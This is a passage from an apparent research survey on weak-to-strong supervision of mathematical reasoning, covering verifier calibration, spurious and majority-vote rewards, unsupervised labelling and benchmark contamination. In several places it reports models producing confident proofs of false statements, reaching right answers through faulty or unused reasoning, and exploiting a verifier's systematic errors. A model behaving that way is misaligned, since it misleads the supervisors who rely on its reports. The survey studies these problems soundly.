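Reranking needs only a correct solution among hundreds of samples. In the robot problem, many samples were correct even though the most common answer was wrong. The students trained by reinforcement learning, however, had to give the right answer on the first try. An evaluator trained on easy problems can evidently pick out good solutions to hard ones, but using it to train a student to produce such solutions on the first try worked much less well.

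### Later tests across difficulty levels

Levels 1 to 5 in MATH record what people find hard, which may not be what models find hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. They used a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

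A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 12% chance if the problem is two units harder. Fitting the formula to all the results at once estimates each problem's difficulty and each model's ability. The correlation between this difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six benchmarks into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin, and tested it on the others. They repeated this for seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Transfer was usually weak and shrank as the difficulty gap between bins grew. At large gaps, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between bins, but the Llama models showed none for most bins.

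This is a finer test than splitting a benchmark in two, and it counts against the idea that easy examples are generally as good as hard ones. But it weakens the earlier results less than Kordi and colleagues suggest. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model untrained. They left out the case in which training and test problems come from the same bin, so they have no direct measure of how much any training could have helped. There may have been little to gain, because the models were already tuned to follow instructions and a GSM8K bin holds only about 130 problems. Their MATH set has 1,324 problems, the same number as there are level-5 problems in the original test set, so its "easy" problems are probably only the easiest of the hardest level.

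Above all, they tested only supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns reward models, which Kordi and colleagues didn't train.

The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on problems about small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger graphs, and a form of reinforcement learning did best, though accuracy still fell as the graphs grew. These graph problems have a fixed procedure that works at any size, whereas a level-5 competition problem often needs an idea that no level-2 problem involves.

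*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher model's word probabilities for them. Students trained on easy questions from GSM8K and students trained on very hard ones from DeepMath-103K both improved substantially and finished within two points of each other on average. A mixture of difficulties generally did better than either. The teacher supplies a signal on every question, so the result doesn't address missing labels. But it suggests that easy questions aren't necessarily poor training material, and that training on only one level of difficulty gives up some improvement.

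The results on reinforcement learning don't all agree. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pikus and others in which training on the hardest examples worked best. But that study gave the models a reward on the hard problems, which a supervisor with an answer key for only the easy problems lacks.

### When to trust a weak verifier's score

A reward model trained on easy problems is a weak verifier: it takes few resources to run but is sometimes wrong. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) asks when a system can act on a weak verifier's score and when it should use a reliable check that takes more resources. It identifies calibration and sharpness as the properties that matter. A score is calibrated if, among all solutions scored 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise for every other value. It is sharp if it is usually close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every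 solution the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help tell right solutions from wrong ones.

For a calibrated score, they prove that the best policy needs only two thresholds. The system rejects solutions that score below the lower one, accepts those above the higher one, and checks those in between. Suppose a check costs 1, accepting a wrong solution costs 5, and rejecting a right one costs 4. At a score of 0.9, accepting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than the 1 for a check. At 0.5, accepting would cost 2.5 and rejecting 2, so checking is best. The thresholds in this example are 0.25 and 0.8.

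Kiyani and colleagues measured how the scores a model gives to solutions of MATH problems change with problem difficulty. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-Chat, another general-purpose model, scored them from 0 to 1.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that were right | 92.2% | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Chance that a right solution outscores a wrong one | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
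| Average score of right solutions | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Average score of wrong solutions | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Average squared error of the score | 0.089 | 0.128 | 0.203 |

The verifier got worse at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones as the problems got harder. Its scores were also closer to the middle of the range at level 5, so more solutions needed a reliable check. When every solution got a reliable check, the system reached 63.5% accuracy at level 5 and used 2.8 checks per problem. When thresholds on the verifier's scores determined which solutions to check, it reached 60% with two checks per problem.

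Although the verifier's squared error rose, its scores, read as probabilities, were less accurate than the average success rate at level 2 and more accurate than it at levels 3 and 5. Giving every level-2 solution the average success rate of 0.922 would produce an error of 0.072, lower than the verifier's 0.089. Using the average rates at levels 3 and 5 would produce errors of 0.143 and 0.250, higher than the verifier's 0.128 and 0.203. The verifier also wasn't overconfident at level 5, where its average score works out at about 0.44, slightly below the true success rate.

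The verifier in this experiment was a prompted DeepSeek-Chat, which had not been trained on easy problems alone, so the table shows how difficulty affects verifiers in general. A reward model that has never seen labels for problems above level 3 might decline faster as problems get harder.

Even a verifier that distinguished right solutions from wrong ones equally well at every level would lose its calibration on harder problems. Suppose a score is five times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones. At level 2, where 92.2% of all solutions are right, about 98% of those with that score are right, compared with only 82% at level 5, where 47.9% of all solutions are right. A supervisor who sets a threshold on easy problems and applies it to hard ones will therefore accept more mistakes than planned.

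Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by adjusting its thresholds as it goes, and its limits on both kinds of error hold without assumptions about the weak verifier. But it depends on sending some solutions for a reliable check, including a few with very high or very low scores. In the MATH experiment, the reliable check was GPT-4o given the true answer. A supervisor with an answer key only for easy problems has no such check on the hard ones, where the thresholds need adjusting.

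Weighted voting is less exposed to this problem, because it compares solutions to the same problem and needs no threshold. If every score on a hard problem is too high by the same factor, the winner doesn't change. At level 5, right solutions scored about 2.5 times as high as wrong ones on average, compared with 2.7 times at level 2. If those averages held within a single problem, the right answer could get half as many votes as a wrong one and still win the weighted vote. The averages often won't hold within a problem, because some wrong solutions score high and a model may repeat them many times. Still, this helps explain why an imperfect reward model can improve reranking on hard problems.

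### Whether hard problems have easy neighbours

In the expansion theory, the easy problems are the covered set and the hard ones are the unlabelled examples. The answer keys contain almost no wrong labels to correct, so success on hard problems would be coverage expansion, which depends on whether the hard problems have enough easy neighbours.

The reinforcement-learning results don't look like coverage expansion. With a perfect key, the coverage bound limits the error on hard problems to the error on easy ones divided by the expansion constant c. The 34.0% student got 46.2% of the easy test problems wrong and 84.0% of the hard ones, so if it was robust, c could be no more than 0.55. For any fixed c, reducing the easy error should lower the limit on the hard error in proportion. Training reduced the easy error by almost 10 points, from 55.9% to 46.2%, but the hard error by only 1 point. This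 doesn't violate the bound, because a small enough c allows any error on hard problems, but then the bound guarantees nothing about them. If c is not small, the student can't have been robust.

The theory fits a process reward model better than it fits a generator. The reward model only classifies each step as correct or incorrect, and a step can have neighbours even when the whole problem has none. The robot problem is at level 5, but a correct solution only divides 1,000 metres by 2.5 hours and multiplies the result by 90/3,600 of an hour. Steps like these are common in easy problems. A generator has to find the right sequence of steps, and an easy problem may give no hint of it.

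The results by topic are consistent with this. Sun and colleagues' combined reward model transferred best to algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, where a wrong step often breaks a rule that also appears in easy problems. It transferred worst to counting and probability, where the mistake is often in deciding what to count and the arithmetic after that can be correct. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has measured how many steps in hard solutions closely resemble steps in easy ones, or whether the reward model is more accurate on those steps.

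Experimenters need the true answers to levels 4 and 5 to score the test, so they can only use problems that people have already solved, which also limits how hard the problems can be. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot reliably label with any amount of effort, such as unsolved problems in science. Level-3 and level-5 competition problems come from the same school syllabus, but an unsolved problem may resemble far fewer solved ones.

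## What a correct final answer does not certify about the reasoning

All of these experiments count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. Researchers who have read the reasoning, or had another model read it, regularly find faulty steps behind right answers. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment trains on those faulty steps as well as on the answers.

### Errors in the filtered solutions

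Yang and colleagues audited the solutions that their student trained on after agreement filtering. They sampled up to 1,000 from each training set and had GPT-4o look for mistakes. A solution counted as sound only if no step contained an error. The results, in per cent, were:

| | Right answers | Weak solutions that were sound | Student's own solutions that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 89.82 | 72.50 | 76.50 |
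| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 87.97 | 73.10 | 73.80 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 92.38 | 80.10 | 77.90 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 46.11 | 32.04 | 39.22 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 30.40 (weak), 31.90 (student) | 26.30 | 29.90 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 24.75 (weak), 25.25 (student) | 21.50 | 25.60 |

A solution can reach the correct final answer despite a faulty step, whereas a wrong answer means the solution contains an error, unless the answer key is faulty. When Llama2-7b is the weak supervisor, about one in five of its correct answers on GSM8K and about three in ten on MATH come from solutions with a faulty step.

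These percentages are rough because GPT-4o may have erred in both directions. Its prompt asked for the misunderstandings "that led to the incorrect solution", which presupposes a mistake and could have produced false alarms. GPT-4o probably also passed some wrong solutions, because in the last row it judged slightly more of the student's solutions sound than had right answers. Sampling could explain so small an excess only if almost every right answer had flawless reasoning behind it, which the other rows make unlikely. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with detailed annotations of olympiad solutions and found that the judges struggled to detect flawed reasoning.

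Training on sounder solutions did not reliably produce better students. Yang and colleagues note that the student's own solutions sometimes trained the better model even though fewer of them were sound. On GSM8K, that could only refer to the comparison with Mistral-7b, where their detailed results show the two students scoring within about half a point of each other. Comparing supervisors gives stronger evidence. Llama2-7b's and Gemma-2b's GSM8K solutions were about equally sound, but the student scored 11 points higher after training on Llama2-7b's.

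This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a model learns best from text similar to its own, since Llama2-7b belongs to the same family as the student and Gemma-2b doesn't. But the two sets also covered different problems, so writing style may not explain the whole difference.

### Outcome and process supervision on GSM8K

In an older experiment without a weak supervisor, people graded the reasoning of trained models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways. In each of several rounds, the outcome-based version generated 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. The process-based version trained on the dataset's human-written solutions.

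They then measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of *right* answers whose reasoning has at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters on 200 problems per model.

| Training, and how the model picked its answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
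| Process-based, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based, outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based, outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

With majority voting, the outcome-based and process-based models differ by only 1.2 points in final-answer accuracy. If we count only problems with both a right answer and sound reasoning, the outcome-based model solves about 61% and the process-based one about 69%. The trace error rates are noisy, but the outcome-based model's rate is higher whether we count only mistakes that both raters marked (7.9% versus 4.8%) or all mistakes that either rater marked (31.7% versus 18.0%).

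One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model's solution correctly finds six masks a day, but then includes the false statement "there are 2 days in a day" before doubling six to get the correct answer, 12. A final-answer filter would keep this solution for the next round of training.

Answer labels were more useful when a separate model learned from them. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on answer labels, but it agreed with human labels of the steps more often (85%) than with the answer labels (77%). They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Reinforcement learning against this reward model, with no human-written reasoning beyond five examples in the prompt, lowered trace error to 5.5%. The best combination, which started from human-written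 solutions, lowered it to 3.4%, with 12.7% of final answers wrong.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Reasoning without errors can still mislead a reader if the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to test whether this happened and whether a reader can follow the reasoning to the answer.

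- **Causal importance of reasoning.** They cut the reasoning off at each point, force the model to answer there, and compare the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. If the model already gives its answer 90% before it starts writing and never changes, the score is 0. If it gives that answer 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, the score is about 0.27 (with logarithms to base 2).
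- **Sufficiency of reasoning.** They delete the answer from the reasoning and have GPT-4o-mini follow what is left, once with the question and once without it. If it reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning scores 1, and otherwise 0.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises with some mathematics, and rewarded only the final answers. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

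The model evidently didn't need written reasoning for many of these tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the training with direct answers only. On tasks where both measures had ended low, accuracy was about the same as with reasoning (5 points higher on average). On the other tasks, it was 18 points lower. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt, before answering a number puzzle.

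Results were better on level-5 MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This suggests that reasoning matters more when the model can't find the answer without it.

But neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, as the paper's MATH example shows. The problem asks for the area where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Its base is 6 and its height is 1.5, so its area is also 4.5. The final answer matches the answer key, and a reader who followed the solution would get 4.5 too.

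Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two ways to raise the measures. On eight tasks where both had been close to 0, they first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model. With 64 examples, sufficiency ended at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them. Their second method was to add either measure to the reward, which generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. This method is closer to the weak-to-strong setting because it needs no expert reasoning, although it still uses an answer key and, for sufficiency, a capable verifier.

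### From final answers to proofs

A proof problem often has no final answer to check, so a grader has to read the argument. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) gave eleven models the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had former olympiad contestants grade the proofs. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less. Yet leading models were already close to top human contestants on competitions that ask only for a number.

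Some of the failures looked like habits from answer-based training. Models checked a pattern on small cases and claimed it held in general, which often works when only the final number is graded. On one problem, QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, correctly deduced that all even numbers were solutions but then put only the number 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues blame training that bases rewards on a boxed answer.

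Their comparison mixes two differences, because the olympiad problems require proofs and are also harder. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) avoids this by grading the reasoning behind right answers to final-answer problems. When two of its human judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, but o3 did notably worse on proofs. Only 59.5% of its answers had a correct proof.

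Proof scores have risen enormously since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a testing platform run by ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. Its results in May 2026 included:

| | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
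| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

It is no longer true that the best models can't write olympiad proofs. Final answers are still a poor guide to who can, since Claude Opus 4.6 was 4 points behind GPT-5.4 on answers and 48 points behind on proofs. (Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, as *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges.)

For the last column, the MathArena team altered statements from recent research papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it had no proof. Even GPT-5.5 gave supposed proofs for more than a quarter of the statements. A supervisor who can't check a proof would have no warning that these were wrong.

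Researchers disagree about whether the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy shrinks as models grow. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that answer accuracy rose steadily with model size, but accuracy that also required valid steps did not rise as steadily. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap shrank for the largest and best models. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 support the 2026 finding, but those of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a high answer score doesn't guarantee a small gap.

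### Faulty solutions under a correct label

Llama2-7b's error rate on the filtered GSM8K problems is 10% when only the final answer is checked. If the whole solution had to be sound, the error rate would be 27.5%, based on GPT-4o's evaluation. Both rates are below 50%, so the expansion theory's first condition holds either way.

The larger problem is that checking final answers misses most of these errors. Filtering with a perfect answer key would remove the 10% of solutions with wrong answers but leave the roughly 17% with right answers and faulty steps, which are nearly two thirds of all faulty solutions. If the student learns to imitate those steps and still reaches the right answers, its PGR and its error in the expansion bounds don't change.

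*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of proof quality, found a similar limit to filtering by answers. Keeping only fully correct solutions changed models' quality ratings, and keeping only solutions with correct final answers produced just part of that change.

It is less clear how much students copy the faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues left early samples out of later training rounds for their outcome-based model because many contained reasoning errors. Its trace error was still higher than the process-based model's, but that model had also learned from human-written solutions, so copying may not be the reason. Bansal and colleagues found no extra faulty reasoning in students trained on the smaller model's solutions, although those solutions had only slightly more hidden errors than the larger model's.

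### What would show whether the errors matter

Yang and colleagues' best students beat their supervisors' final-answer accuracy on GSM8K by 9 to 35 points, even though roughly a fifth to a quarter of the solutions in the first-round training sets contained an error. Other students' accuracy improved even when every solution they trained on had a wrong answer.

Uesato and colleagues argue that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so training for right answers should improve the reasoning more than it would in other domains. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) goes further, claiming that rewarding correct answers implicitly promotes correct reasoning. It proposes a stricter form of pass@k, which counts a sample as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

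*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) traces some correct answers to recall, where the model jumps to an answer that its reasoning hasn't established. Rewarding the whole solution, graded against a rubric for each problem, consistently worked better than rewarding the answer alone. This suggests that a correct answer doesn't capture everything that matters about the reasoning.

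Final accuracy can't show whether a student has learned its weak supervisor's reasoning errors, because students that reason well and students that reason badly can get the same score, as Uesato and colleagues' models nearly did. A better test would train two copies of a student on the same problems and final answers, one with the supervisor's solutions as written and the other with only the faulty steps repaired. Graders would then read both copies' solutions to new problems, including some that require proofs. If the two reasoned equally well, grouping solutions by final answer would lose little. If the first copy made more reasoning errors at the same final accuracy, the hidden errors would have passed from supervisor to student.

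The same grading would allow a stricter PGR that counts a problem as solved only if the final answer is correct and the reasoning is sound. Yang and colleagues audited the solutions their student models trained on but not the ones those models wrote in the test, so the stricter PGR can't be calculated from their results.

Grading is less of an obstacle than it was. In Petrov and colleagues' study, two of the three model graders inflated scores, in one case by a factor of more than 20. But on the USAMO 2026 proofs, MathArena's panel of three model judges came within a point of the human-reviewed scores for each of three leading models. A single judge could still be far off. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.1% instead of 47.0%. An experimenter can use such a panel to measure the student's reasoning, but a weak supervisor has no stronger models to call on. Letting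 the student grade itself is a poor substitute, since three of the four models that *The Open Proof Corpus* tested were less accurate at grading their own proofs than other models' proofs.

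## Other explanations of the gains: latent ability, contamination and noise

A student that improves after training on a weak supervisor's solutions might have improved without the supervisor. Llama2-70b solved more than half of the GSM8K test problems with only four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt, so it had some of this ability before the training. Researchers can measure a supervisor's contribution by training the same model again with labels that carry less information, or none. The closest experiments come from reinforcement learning, where researchers have rewarded models at random, for wrong answers, or for matching the majority vote among their own answers.

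### Random rewards and wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Yuan and colleagues used as their 7B student. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours the solutions with above-average rewards among several to the same problem. Only the rule for giving rewards changed between runs. The gains on MATH-500 were:

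| A solution earned a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the majority of 64 samples drawn before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put anything at all in an answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must come from something the model could already do. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update once it has changed a word's probability by more than a set proportion. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word with probability 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72, but it can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Random rewards push the word's probability up and down equally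 often, but clipping cancels some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so the probability tends to rise. A word with probability 0.1 can reach both its limits, 0.08 and 0.12, so clipping can cancel pushes in both directions. Training on random rewards therefore strengthens the model's existing habits.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest, which gives an overall accuracy of about 49%. Spurious rewards raised the share with code to 90% or more. If every solution had contained code and accuracy with code had stayed at 60.9%, overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points. So the switch to code explains at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

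Spurious rewards rarely helped the Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models that Shao and colleagues tested, and made some of them worse. Later papers suggest that gains from such rewards are less specific to Qwen than those results implied. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model too, though only on two kinds of logic task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" that were strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although the training contained no real problems or correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

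The mechanism is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, lists clipping, contamination and the model's general strength as rival explanations, and leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

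Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, adding irrelevant filler text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on true answers raised the model's score from about 49% to about 78%. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the score rose from 60.2% to about 80%. The starting scores differed by 11 points and the final scores by about 2, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on how badly the original prompt suited the model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the baselines in several such papers with official scores, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

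Yuan and colleagues' 7B student scored 71.2% after training on all of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, and 70.2% after training on only the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with random rewards took the same model to about 71%. The set-ups differ, and fine-tuning on text isn't reinforcement learning, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But the 71.2% score gives no reason to think that the student learned any mathematics from the unfiltered solutions. Its score of 79.0% after training on only the correct solutions is harder to explain away.

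### A model that votes on its own answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, removed the separate supervisor but still compared final answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test problems without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, the most common final answer becomes the label, and solutions that match it earn a reward. The labels change as the model improves.

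Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, and its learning curve came close to that of a copy trained on the true answers to the same problems. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct went from 48.6% to 63.7%, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct from 40.8% to 51.0%. Shao and colleagues ran the method on ten models and found that it worked on the Qwen models but often brought no gain on the others. The two teams disagree about Llama, so the result probably depends on details of the set-up.

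A model trained this way can outperform the source of its labels. On AMC problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average single-answer accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. In a weak-to-strong experiment, we would credit such a gain to the student's ability to generalize beyond its supervisor, but this experiment used only one model.

Some of the improvement seems to have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately:

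| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 25.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy after | 71.2% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| Tokens per solution before | 2,339 | 2,125 | 2,121 | 1,775 | 1,751 |
| Tokens per solution after | 624 | 614 | 672 | 784 | 985 |

They attribute the smaller gains at levels 4 and 5 to the model lacking the knowledge to learn from harder problems. That seems right, but the results at level 1 are strange. The untrained model did worse on level 1 problems than on level 3 problems, and it wrote its longest solutions to them, under a limit of 3,072 tokens. It probably solved many of them but then failed to stop, or to give the answer in a form the grading program could read. If so, much of the 45-point gain at level 1 comes from learning to stop and to present the answer correctly.

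Zuo and colleagues report that on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. They attribute this to wrong answers tending to differ from one another, which is also why agreement between two models is informative. Suppose a model attempts a problem 20 times. Three attempts end in 12, one ends in the right answer, 10, and the other sixteen all end in different wrong answers. The label is 12, the most common answer. That label is wrong, but the sixteen other wrong solutions correctly get no reward, so 80% of the rewards are right.

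The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Every rewarded solution in the example was wrong, and because the model solved only 12.9% of these problems, a rule that never rewarded anything would be right about 87% of the time while teaching the model nothing. A better measure, often called J, is the chance that a right solution earns a reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. J is 1 on the 37% of problems with a correct label. On the others it is only about −0.17, if the wrong majority has a 16.6% share, the average for the most common answer. Overall J is about 0.26, so the votes did carry information, nearly all of it from problems that the majority got right.

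When the majority answer is wrong, training reinforces the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows from round to round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote keeps only the winning answer and discards all other information about the spread of answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to later reports of outright collapse.

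*Checking the Checkers* concludes more generally that the structure of a noisy verifier's errors matters as well as their number, because a model can learn to exploit a mistake that the verifier makes systematically. A model can do this only if it is capable enough to produce the solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts. This is discouraging for weak-to-strong supervision, where the supervisor's errors are systematic and the student is by design the more capable model.

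### Labels that nobody supplied

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without supervision altogether on a related task, judging whether a given solution to a GSM8K problem is right. Their model was the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. It labels a set of 2,560 solutions as true or false, and a search looks for the labelling with the highest score:

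score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all reflect a single concept. The second term uses the fact that two solutions to the same problem with different final answers cannot both be right. The search starts from eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a solution, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

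On 2,971 test solutions, the model scored 77.0% after training on its own labels, 78.1% after training on true labels, and 75.1% after training on labels from GPT-4o, a much larger model. Without training or examples, it did no better than guessing. The standard error on a test of this size is about 0.8 points, so the difference between training on its own labels and on true ones is too small to interpret. True labels added little because the model already had a concept of a correct solution, and the search only had to find it.

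Wen and colleagues also tested whether Llama simply tolerates noisy labels. They randomly flipped some true labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels, then used each set as examples in the prompt. The model's own labels worked substantially better, so the error rate alone doesn't determine what a student learns. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a student can learn better from its own solutions than from a weak model's.

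The method fails when the model lacks the concept. It did no better than chance at picking the "better" of two poems when "better" meant mentioning the sun. Results in mathematics showed signs of the same limit. A chat assistant that Wen and colleagues trained from Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average but did worse on mathematics and coding. On a hard mathematics test for reward models, most of the models they trained scored near chance, while one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

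*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of methods that search for answers without supervision. In this theory, the pretrained model acts as a prior, and the search finds the set of answers that is jointly most probable under it. The paper describes the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised. On that view, weak supervision and unsupervised search both draw on the same pretraining, so an experiment has to compare the two to show that the supervisor adds anything.

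### Models that had seen the test

A student may also already know the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut benchmark problems short and had models continue the text. From the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem ("For how many positive integers n > 1 is"), Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest word for word, a question about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and then solved it correctly. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%:

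| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, a set released after the model. This strongly suggests that the model saw the MATH problems in training. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation sets are very similar.

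Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards only help Qwen retrieve what it has memorized, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis. To test this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Rewards for correct answers steadily improved performance on these expressions, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. On AIME 2025, which contains problems written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues likewise found a clear advantage for rewards based on true answers, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

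The arithmetic test doesn't quite settle whether contamination explains the gains. Evaluating an expression to ten decimal places is a different skill from solving a competition problem, and habits that help with one may be useless for the other. Contamination also doesn't easily explain why random rewards helped a checkpoint of OLMo-2. It probably explains much of the gain for Qwen2.5 on MATH and less of the gain elsewhere.

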